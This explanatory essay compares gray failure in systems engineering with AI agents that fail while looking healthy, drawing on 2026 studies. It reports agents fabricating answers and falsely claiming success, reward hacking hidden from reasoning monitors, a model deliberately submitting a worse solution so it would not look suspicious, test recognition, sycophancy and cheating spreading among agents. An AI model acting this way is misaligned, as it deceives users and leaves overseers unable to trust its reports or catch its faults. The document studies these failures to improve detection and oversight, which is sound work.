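Claude Code and Codex are agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task. A single model call turns one piece of text into another, usually for a person to read. An agent can also run scheduled jobs, use tools such as databases and web services, and save notes for later jobs. Each result becomes part of the model's next input, and at the end the agent reports in prose on what it did. If a tool fails, the error message may reach the model as more text to write about.

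*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) uses the term "fail-plausible" for a system that turns an internal error into coherent but false output. The study covers a personal assistant that Wu designed and runs on one Mac. The assistant had about 40 scheduled jobs, used models from eight providers and sent its results over WhatsApp and Discord.

### How a bad character became a platform crisis

One nightly job looked for connections among about 290 saved notes. A model first extracted "signals" from the notes in batches, and a further model call combined them into an analysis. One night this went wrong in steps:

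1. Text copied from the web contained half of a two-part character code, which isn't valid on its own.
2. The program writing the request to the model stopped when it reached this character, so the request was incomplete.
3. The software that passes requests to the models rejected it with the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. The job's logging function printed the error on the same channel that the job used for its results. The calling program stored everything from that channel as signals.
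5. The second model call received error messages in place of signals, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
6. The assistant sent this to the user as a routine digest.

No test failed and no alarm went off. Wu's most important repair changed one symbol in the code so that log messages went to a separate channel for errors.

In the postmortems, Wu divides each cause into three parts. The trigger is the outside event that starts the failure, here the bad character. The amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, here the mixing of log messages with results. The concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing, such as the quiet-hours filter that suppressed alerts on both channels during a nine-hour outage of the same assistant. Wu argues that repairs should target amplifiers and concealers, because there will always be new triggers. Every failure that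 recurred during the study had received a fix only for its trigger.

### Five kinds of silent failure

Wu documented 22 silent failures between April 9 and June 2, 2026. A silent failure is one whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform quirks | 1 | A macOS text tool stopped at an invalid character and disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
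| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | An exhausted usage quota reached the user only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication | 4 | The "platform crisis" |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days |

Wu reports silences of 13 hours to 60 days, although the nine-hour outage was shorter. In the 13-hour case, the assistant saved a "task complete" note in a file whose name had a special meaning in the surrounding software. The note made the model answer every message with a fixed acknowledgment, which another program removed before delivery, so the user got no replies.

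The backups failed for 60 days because macOS didn't allow scheduled jobs to use the external disk. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, and the empty output was recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six explanations before finding the cause in the operating system's log.

Two of the four fabrication incidents clearly fit the definition of fail-plausible. One is the platform crisis. In the other, the assistant mixed an old system alert into its answer to an unrelated question and told the user to change a security setting. In the third incident, a model call failed and an ordinary script filled the gap with leftover headings that looked like a weekly review. No model wrote that false output, so this kind of failure isn't unique to language models, although Wu suggests it is. In the fourth, a model read accurate but unlabeled information and announced a software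 release that hadn't happened. Wu's account of that case doesn't describe any internal error.

### What the figures measure

A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70 percent of the failures, for instance because a digest seemed shallow or hadn't arrived. The assistant's 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks of its rules detected almost none. This is partly because the study included an incident only if every automated indicator had stayed normal for a time, which excluded any failure that the tests caught at once. The Microsoft studies of incident detection had no such rule, which helps explain why monitors did so much better there.

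Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place beforehand could have caught them. Those checks could not have fully prevented any of the 15 and would have given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check the aspect that failed. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again. The finding that the earlier checks would have fully prevented none of the incidents doesn't show that they were useless. It has the same selection problem as the 70 percent figure, since a failure that those checks prevented would never have become an incident.

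Some of the checks were useless, however, because the program that ran them looked for each check's code under one field name, and 67 checks had their code under another. For months the program ran an empty instruction for each of these and recorded a pass. Wu found this through "sabotage validation", which means deliberately breaking what a check guards, confirming that the check fails, and undoing the damage. A new check kept passing when it should have failed, which led Wu to the other 67. The same method exposed checks that searched the code for a certain phrase and found it in their own text.

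The study covers one system with one operator, and Wu notes that an unusually attentive operator may have raised the 70 percent figure. Anthropic's Claude helped build the assistant, write the postmortems and draft the paper, and no independent reviewer classified the incidents. Wu has published the postmortems and code, so outsiders can check many of the numbers. The study omits failures that nobody had noticed by the time it ended, so the longest time a failure went unnoticed may be more than 60 days.

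*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a similar problem in a test program for agents. The program sent a model a setting it didn't accept, then discarded the error that the model's provider returned. Every task failed after a single model call, but the log looked plausible. Among other remedies, the paper recommends checking that each task makes a minimum number of model calls.

### Automating the reader

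In October 2026, Wu published a follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, about a program that reads the assistant's output each day as a user would. The program uses five fixed rules to check for signs of past failures, such as error codes in a digest or the same filler text three times. If any rule matches, a language model judges the text, and the program discards any evidence the model cites that isn't word for word in the text.

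In tests without the language model, the rules caught all six known cases and raised no false alarms on four good texts. They caught none of four new kinds of fabrication, such as an invented conference acceptance. Wu had derived the rules from past incidents, so the perfect score on known cases shows only that the rules work as designed.

Wu also found that 16 of 24 incidents left no false text for such a program to read. If the user discovered 70 percent of the original 22 failures, or about 15, and at most eight incidents left false text, then roughly half of the discoveries depended on something else, such as noticing that a message never came. A program that reads only the messages the assistant sends can't detect that a message is missing.

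Wu fixed one false alarm on the first day of live use. The program then raised no flags in a 26-day trial, in the first 12 recorded days of full operation, or in another 56 daily records through October 5. Its precision in full operation is therefore undefined. Either there was nothing to catch or the program missed it, and Wu had committed in advance not to present a quiet period as a success.

The program had ten silent failures of its own. In one, it read the first 2,000 characters of a document, found that its sample ended mid-word, and reported that the document was cut off. In another, its startup script never loaded the setting that switched it from trial mode to full operation. Wu later found similar faults elsewhere in the system. A log checker reported "ok" even if the whole log was missing. Two jobs saved 327 notes with no real content over five months while reporting success.

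### When tools fail

Automated workflows can also fail silently without a language model. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, Bholani (2026) ran 19 scenarios with simulated tools, many of which included tool failures. A fixed workflow built with the agent framework LangGraph silently dropped steps in three scenarios, each time because several tools failed at once. In one, the workflow refunded a customer and finished normally without sending a confirmation, because email and text messaging were both down.

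That workflow made no model calls. An agent that consulted a model at every step had no silent failures but needed 123 model calls. Bholani simulated the model too, and no tool returned incorrect data, so this result doesn't show that real models are safer. Bholani also designed a third system, which performed best in the comparison.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents built on real models over 2,100 runs with planned tool faults. The agents found the right answer in 45.6 percent of runs and reported a problem or gave no result in 37.1 percent. In the remaining 17.3 percent, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

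The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents gave false answers in 38.3 percent of runs. One agent added up half of a table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When a tool refused permission to open a file, agents gave false answers in 15.3 percent of runs and failed honestly in 78.1 percent.

These results suggest that Wu's account needs refining. An agent usually reports an error that it gets in reply to its own request. But in the platform-crisis incident, the second model call received the error as if it were data from the notes, with no sign that an earlier request had failed.

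Some tools return wrong data and mark the request as successful. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) found that 11 of 15 public research services do this for at least one plausible mistake in a query. Many ignored a misnamed filter, and one count was 691 times too large.

An agent can detect an ignored filter with extra queries. If N is the number of records that match, a correct service must satisfy

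N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose 120 records match condition A, and 30 of those also match B. Querying for A with B should return 30 records, and querying for A without B should return 90, for a total of 120. If the service ignores the filter for B, both queries return 120, the same as the query for A alone, and their sum is 240 instead of 120.

Dip and colleagues tested what agents do with this evidence. Seven open-weight models asked a catalog for counts that were silently wrong.

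| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warn the model | 70.1% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% |

The models often mentioned the warning and gave the wrong number anyway. Withholding the count almost always prevented a wrong answer, but the models then usually gave no answer instead of a correct one. Three newer commercial models behaved similarly, giving wrong answers 70.2 percent of the time without the check and 0.5 percent of the time when the software withheld the count.

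### False reports of success

Agents also report success on tasks they haven't completed. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on tasks that depended on a file they couldn't open. On average, the models didn't mention the problem in 62.5 percent of cases. In another test, they were asked for a document that didn't exist and invented it 45 percent of the time. Explicit instructions not to guess reduced the concealment but didn't end it.

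Agents can produce plausible but incomplete output even when no tool fails. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 recent models to review sets of files small enough to fit in their input. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In most of those runs, it claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that opened every file. The researchers designed the five scenarios to be demanding, so the rates may be lower on easier work. They suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work, but they did not test this.

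*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the state of a database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Agents claimed success in 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 48 percent of failed retail tasks, but in only 3 percent of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the customer's ability to check may not fully explain the gap.

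These studies use very different denominators, which explains much of the spread in their figures.

| Study | Runs counted | False or misleading reports |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Tasks with an unreadable file | 62.5% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Runs with a planned tool fault | 17.3% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | All reviews | 54.6% |
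| Advani | All failed customer-service tasks | 35.6% |
| Advani | All customer-service tasks | 6.2% |

None of these percentages measures the rate in everyday use. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, which analyzes 20,574 real coding sessions. They found 16,118 cases in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and 22.58 percent of these involved a false report by the agent about its own work. The rate of objections fell over time, but the share involving false reports rose. These figures omit false reports that developers believed. Bug reports also omit errors that nobody noticed, yet *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) found more silent errors (108) than crashes (71) in them.

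Asking another model to check the work helps less than one might expect. In Advani's test, if people could review a tenth of all conversations, the best model judge would have found 13 percent of the false successes. A simple classifier based on word patterns would have found 72 percent, though half of its flags would have been false alarms. Direct measurement is more reliable where possible. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents that made computer-aided designs in a single pass wrongly claimed success in 22 of 156 attempts. When agents had to measure the design before claiming success, the number fell to five.

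### Is it worse than gray failure?

Wu calls fail-plausible output "strictly worse for the observer" than gray failure, because gray failure deprives a detector of evidence while fail-plausible output gives a person false evidence. Wu is right where detection depends on user complaints. Many gray failures are discovered that way, as with the Azure virtual machine that nobody could log in to. A user who believes the analysis of a platform crisis has no reason to complain, so user-side detection misses the error, as it does any other wrong answer that users accept.

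But false evidence of health predates AI agents. ZooKeeper's "imok" response misled engineers in the same way, and a defective processor can give users a plausible wrong number. A language model also adds an explanation, which makes the error look like information.

Wu also describes fail-plausible output as the dominant failure class in agent systems and the hardest to see, but the study's data support neither claim. Fabrication accounted for 4 of the 22 incidents, and the longest silent failure was a failed backup. A false digest sent to one person does less harm than a gray failure that makes a cloud service unusable for thousands, although an agent that invents a medical record could do more damage than either.

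Agents' output can also be easier to check than a slow disk or a faulty switch, because software can compare a claim with the record of what the tools returned. Kaynar and colleagues combined such comparisons with supervision by a stronger model, which cut false answers from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. The comparison works only if the tools returned complete and correct data. If a tool returns half of a table and the agent adds up that half correctly, the answer will match the record and still be wrong.

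## Where the comparison with misbehaving AI components holds and breaks

An AI agent that reports success on a task it has failed looks much like a gray failure, because the records show it working while someone is harmed. Engineers have spent decades developing defenses against components that fail while appearing healthy. How well each defense applies to misbehaving AI models depends on what it assumes about the component.

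### Observer and reactor in an AI system

The four roles in the model of gray failure all have counterparts.

| Role | In a storage service | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| System core | Storage machines | A trained model and the software around it |
| Observer | Heartbeats and health checks | Graders in training, tests before release, monitors in use |
| Reactor | Software that restarts or removes machines | The training process, and operators who release, correct or withdraw a model |
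| Applications | Programs and people that use the storage | Users, and other people whom the model's output affects |

The last row stretches the original definition, which covers only whoever uses the system. A model can also harm people who never use it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments in which all of these roles appear on a small scale. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular test inputs and to report any task that couldn't be completed. Software labeled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

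Some agents cheated by writing code that returned whatever the faulty test expected. These were gray failures, because the software accepted the code even though it would have given users a wrong answer for that input. The software also raised false alarms by rejecting agents that solved the problem correctly.

The comparison fits least well during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is an observer and the training software is a reactor. But unlike software that restarts a storage machine without changing its design, this reactor changes the component itself so that it will score higher with the observer.

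### Monitors that measure a proxy

Every health check measures a proxy that is easier to test than what users need. ZooKeeper's "imok" reply proved that one thread could answer, but users needed the leader to write data. A grader that runs a set of tests on a model's code has the same limitation, because the user wants code that works in cases the tests don't cover. The advice to compare the monitor's evidence with users' experience therefore applies directly to AI.

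However, the gap between the proxy and the real goal can arise differently in an AI model. Training repeatedly adjusts a model to score better with its grader, whereas no such process shaped the "imok" reply from ZooKeeper's leader. The trained model may then pursue the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

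To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader:

1. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences.
2. They gave both copies tasks in which the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.
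3. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

The measure is

gap = P(breaks promise | grader rewards completion) − P(breaks promise | grader rewards honesty)

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the company's leadership, and zero for one that ignores both. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the task, because a model might disbelieve such a statement or treat it as a trap.

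They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewarded completion. The early version's result is harder to interpret because both sets of documents pushed its rate of promise-breaking well below the starting level. The researchers suspect that documents about promises made the model more honest in general.

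The same trend appeared in the average of 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied among them. The researchers also tried documents that set two other parties against each other, with no grader involved. With these documents, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little during training. This is the best evidence that the model had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just easier to influence with documents.

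These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results show what training for ability alone can produce, not how the released model behaved. Training a model to exploit flaws in its tests had an even clearer effect. It raised the average shift toward the grader's preference in gpt-oss-120b, an open model, from 33 to 86 points.

Monitors measure proxies in both fields, but fixing the monitor is less dependable for AI. Azure could have fixed its heartbeats by rerouting them, but if developers add a better test to a model's training, a reward-seeking model can learn to satisfy that test too. Højmark and colleagues argue, without having tested it, that more varied training may not remove reward-seeking at all, because a model that correctly predicts its grader always scores well.

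### Components that adapt to being measured

Hardware sometimes behaves differently under test, as with the disks that slowed down only in their vibrating racks. But those disks had not become better at passing tests, and testing them in the rack would have revealed the fault.

Measuring a model can change it if the result feeds back into its training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accidental example. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking (earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading) also reached the model's written reasoning.

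According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

Reading the 61 percent as a fall in the number of openly discussed hacks doesn't fit the other figures. If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The model may have come to describe its hacks in fewer or milder words. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement while silent hacking roughly quadrupled.

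In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed about the same. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google treats the accident as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy accompanies Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

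The accident doesn't show that the model intended to hide anything. Whenever the reasoning mentioned a hack, the score went down, so training made such mentions rarer. The hacks themselves still earned points often enough to persist. This process would produce hacks that the reasoning didn't mention even in a model that was unaware its reasoning was being read.

Evidence of intent would have to show that the model's behavior depends on whether it expects somebody to notice. A few transcripts suggest this. In one published by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, a model told not to use code considered using it anyway. It reasoned that others could see the code run and decided to obey. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse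 solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Researchers chose these transcripts because they were striking, so they prove that such reasoning occurs but give little evidence of how often. The two explanations call for different responses from an operator. Removing the penalty on the reasoning should help with the effect Google described, but it would do nothing about a model that behaves well only where it expects somebody to look.

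### Tests that a model can recognize

A model that changes its behavior when observed would first have to tell a test from real use, and current models are fairly good at this. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were tests. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

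Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost never showing such awareness to nearly matching American models within a few months.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether models can recognize a test when asked. Their results don't show whether a model considers the question unprompted and acts on the answer. Counting how often models mention a test in their reasoning doesn't show this either, since a model may recognize a test without writing so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such mentions extremely rare and treats the count as a lower bound for this reason.

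The evidence on whether models behave differently when tested is mixed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that models that say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' safety decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what would be expected if they were feigning good behavior when tested.

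Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test moved the success rate in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the other if it was wrong. The models with the largest gaps also misstated the test's purpose most often. Some failed safety tests may therefore be false alarms that occur because a model misunderstood what the examiners wanted.

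A newer model may respond differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a researcher who posts as peralice, reports the effect of adding one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The line described the environment as part of a benchmark that measures agents' behavior. Cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34 percent to 7 percent, while cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 percent to 53 percent. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

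Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, point in a similar direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts in Anthropic's automated audit showed internal signs of test recognition linked to a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the figure was 32 to 36 percent. These figures are indirect because a judge model scored the transcripts from readouts of the model's internal state. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the recognition changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

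Recognition at this level can already spoil an assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a frontier model mentioned being tested so often that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether it was misaligned. But a model would have to recognize tests much more reliably for a frequent fault to stay hidden. Suppose a model recognizes 89 percent of tests and misbehaves in all the others. If its failures to recognize tests are independent, its chance of getting through 50 tests without misbehaving is 0.89^50, or about 0.3 percent. However, a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize similar ones, and misbehavior that is rare even in real use could easily fail to appear in 50 tests.

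Microsoft's one-packet network probes had a milder version of this problem, because they didn't resemble real traffic closely enough. OpenAI is trying to make its model tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes tests that start from real conversations with a recent model, with identifying details removed. With models, realistic tests also help by giving the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

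### When users like the fault

Users noticed the unreachable virtual machine at Azure and the decline in Claude's answers before the monitors did. In April 2025, however, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, turned out to be sycophantic even though users had judged it favorably before its release. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

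OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Results from tests on stored examples were generally good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' response. Willison (2025), a software developer, likened the account to a good outage postmortem.

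The users' approval was part of the fault. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a training signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then used user ratings to help decide whether to release the update. A bias toward agreeable answers could therefore affect both the training signal and the observations used to judge the update.

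OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday its monitoring, including user feedback, had made clear that something was wrong. Users' evidence was therefore useful, but the trial had measured whether people liked the answers, and the answers harmed some people by being likable. In the strict model of gray failure, a pleased user counts as a healthy application, so this case falls in the same cell of the grid as a system with no fault.

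Users can also misjudge a model because its explanation is convincing. In peralice's tests, a grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. After skimming the runs, peralice believed the model's descriptions and suspected bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

The case for user-side detection is weakest when a failure harms someone other than the user. Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications, and the model wrongly rejects qualified people. The company may be happy with its shortlist, while the rejected applicants seldom learn why they were turned down and have no way to give feedback on the model. Detectors such as Panorama rely on errors that callers see, and here the caller is the company, which sees none. To find the mistakes, someone would have to check the rejected applications.

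### Models that make the same mistakes

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes treating unreliable or malicious AI components like the faulty machines in a Byzantine fault-tolerant system, and having several components decide by consensus. In principle this doesn't require anyone to know why a model misbehaves, which is attractive when its inner workings are hard to inspect.

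The 3f + 1 rule still applies, but Byzantine voting requires correct replicas to give identical answers, and two good models will word the same answer differently. Voting is therefore easiest for short answers. For longer ones, someone has to decide which answers match, and if another model does this, it can make mistakes too.

Measurements suggest that different models' errors overlap a good deal. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random picks among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great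 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable, and that models used as judges tend to favor models similar to themselves.

A small example shows what this costs. Suppose three models each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong on

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent

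of questions. Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from questions that mislead all three. The majority is then wrong on about 5.8 percent. Adding more models of the same kind can bring the rate down toward 5 percent but never below it, because the vote always fails on the shared errors.

Agents can also pick up the same fault from one another. When Vaid's agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. If four of them voted and cheated independently, the chance that two or more cheated would be under 3 percent. But when the agents could read a record showing that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94 percent cheated. At that rate, at least two of the four would almost always cheat, and the vote would be useless. Replicas that vote should therefore not see one another's work before voting, though agents are often put in a team so that they can read one another's work.

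Review, a different kind of redundancy, worked well in one of the same experiments. Vaid gave submissions to a reviewer that used the same model as the workers, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A model that often cheats as a worker can evidently recognize the cheat as a reviewer. This cheat was visible in the code, so the result may not hold for subtler faults. Still, it suggests that giving models different tasks or different evidence may help more than asking several for the same answer.

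### Cheating that spreads among agents

Misbehavior among AI agents might sustain itself much as a retry storm does, if each cheat becomes an example that leads other agents to cheat.

Vaid looked for this in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and could read the code its six neighbors had submitted in the previous round, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 11 percent cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. Three rounds later, the share was 30 percent where the honest agents stayed silent and 12 percent where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

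Cheating passed between neighbors. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. About three quarters of the agents in each network were free to choose, so a cheater had 4.5 such neighbors on average. If one cheating neighbor raises an agent's chance of cheating by 42 points, each cheater adds

4.5 × 0.42 ≈ 1.9

new cheaters in the next round. A number above one would mean that cheating could keep spreading with no help from the planted agent.

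This estimate is probably too high. Many of the agents behind the 44 percent had several cheating neighbors, and neighbors of the same cheater may have other cheating neighbors in common. Some problems may also be easier to cheat on, in which case agents in the same network would tend to cheat on the same problems even without copying each other.

The experiment can't show whether this was a metastable failure, because such a failure continues after its trigger ends, and here the planted agent kept cheating in every round. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so if there was a feedback loop, it didn't carry over to the new task.

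In smaller teams, cheating began without any planted agent. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. But that trigger remained in the instructions for all three rounds.

Within a single conversation, cheating continued after its trigger was removed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were then given a second problem with an empty record, and 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. No other agent was supplying examples by then, so this looks like an effect of the agent's memory of the conversation rather than a feedback loop between agents.

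A better test would be to remove the planted cheater after one round, continue the same task for many more rounds, and compare the amount of cheating with that in networks that never had a planted cheater. If cheating stayed high only in the networks that had one, that would be good evidence of a sustaining effect.

The remedies for overload also carry over imperfectly. When a server rejects a request, the request leaves the queue, but a rejected cheat stayed in the shared record as an example. Of the agents that saw one after the reviewer's verdict, 34 percent cheated too. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread, which would be closer to removing requests from a queue.

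How much of this applies depends on the model. Vaid ran most of the experiments on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### Specifications and restarts

Mathematics specifies the correct results of a processor's calculations, but a complete specification is hard to write for an ordinary cloud service and even harder to write for an AI model.

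When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. This didn't help, because no release test checked for sycophancy. Writing such a test requires deciding how much agreement is too much, and the answer may differ for someone who wants a recipe and someone in a mental health crisis.

Other standards are clear but hard to check. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, Claude should behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. No single test can verify this, because the requirement also covers behavior outside tests. Narrow rules are easier to check. Vaid's ban on code aimed at particular test inputs was specific enough that language models reading the code confirmed at least 99.4 percent of the flags from Vaid's revised detector in six experiments.

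Restarting also works differently for a model, because a new conversation clears only what the model picked up in the old one. When Vaid gave the second problem to fresh agents with only their predecessors' notes, 39 percent cheated after an accepted cheat and 32 percent after an empty record, so most of the carryover disappeared. But every new conversation uses the same trained weights, so a habit learned in training will return, much as corruption returned after ByteDance restarted a machine with a faulty GPU.

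When a model learns a fault in training, operators can return to an earlier version. OpenAI could do this with GPT-4o because it had a previous version with more balanced answers. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the harm, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

Developers may not always have a good version to return to. The early version of o3 was much less sensitive to its grader than the late one, but before it read the invented documents, it still broke its promises well over 40 percent of the time. If an unwanted tendency grows gradually throughout training, every earlier version has some of it, and the versions with the least of it are probably the least capable.

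### What carries over

| Assumption in systems engineering | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor measures a proxy for what users need | Fully | Graders and tests are proxies too, and training can widen the gap |
| Measuring a component doesn't change how it behaves | Not for models trained on the results | A penalty can remove the evidence and leave the fault, and some models may act on recognizing a test |
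| Users notice harm | Partly | Users may like a harmful answer, and third parties may have no way to report harm |
| Extra copies outvote a faulty one | Partly | Different models share many errors, and agents copy one another |
| A failure can outlast its trigger | Partly | Cheating spreads between agents, but no experiment has removed the trigger and shown that the spread continues |
| A specification defines failure | Partly | Narrow rules are checkable, but broad standards of behavior leave much to judgment |
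| A restart restores a healthy state | Partly | A new conversation clears what the model picked up in the last one, but not what it learned in training |
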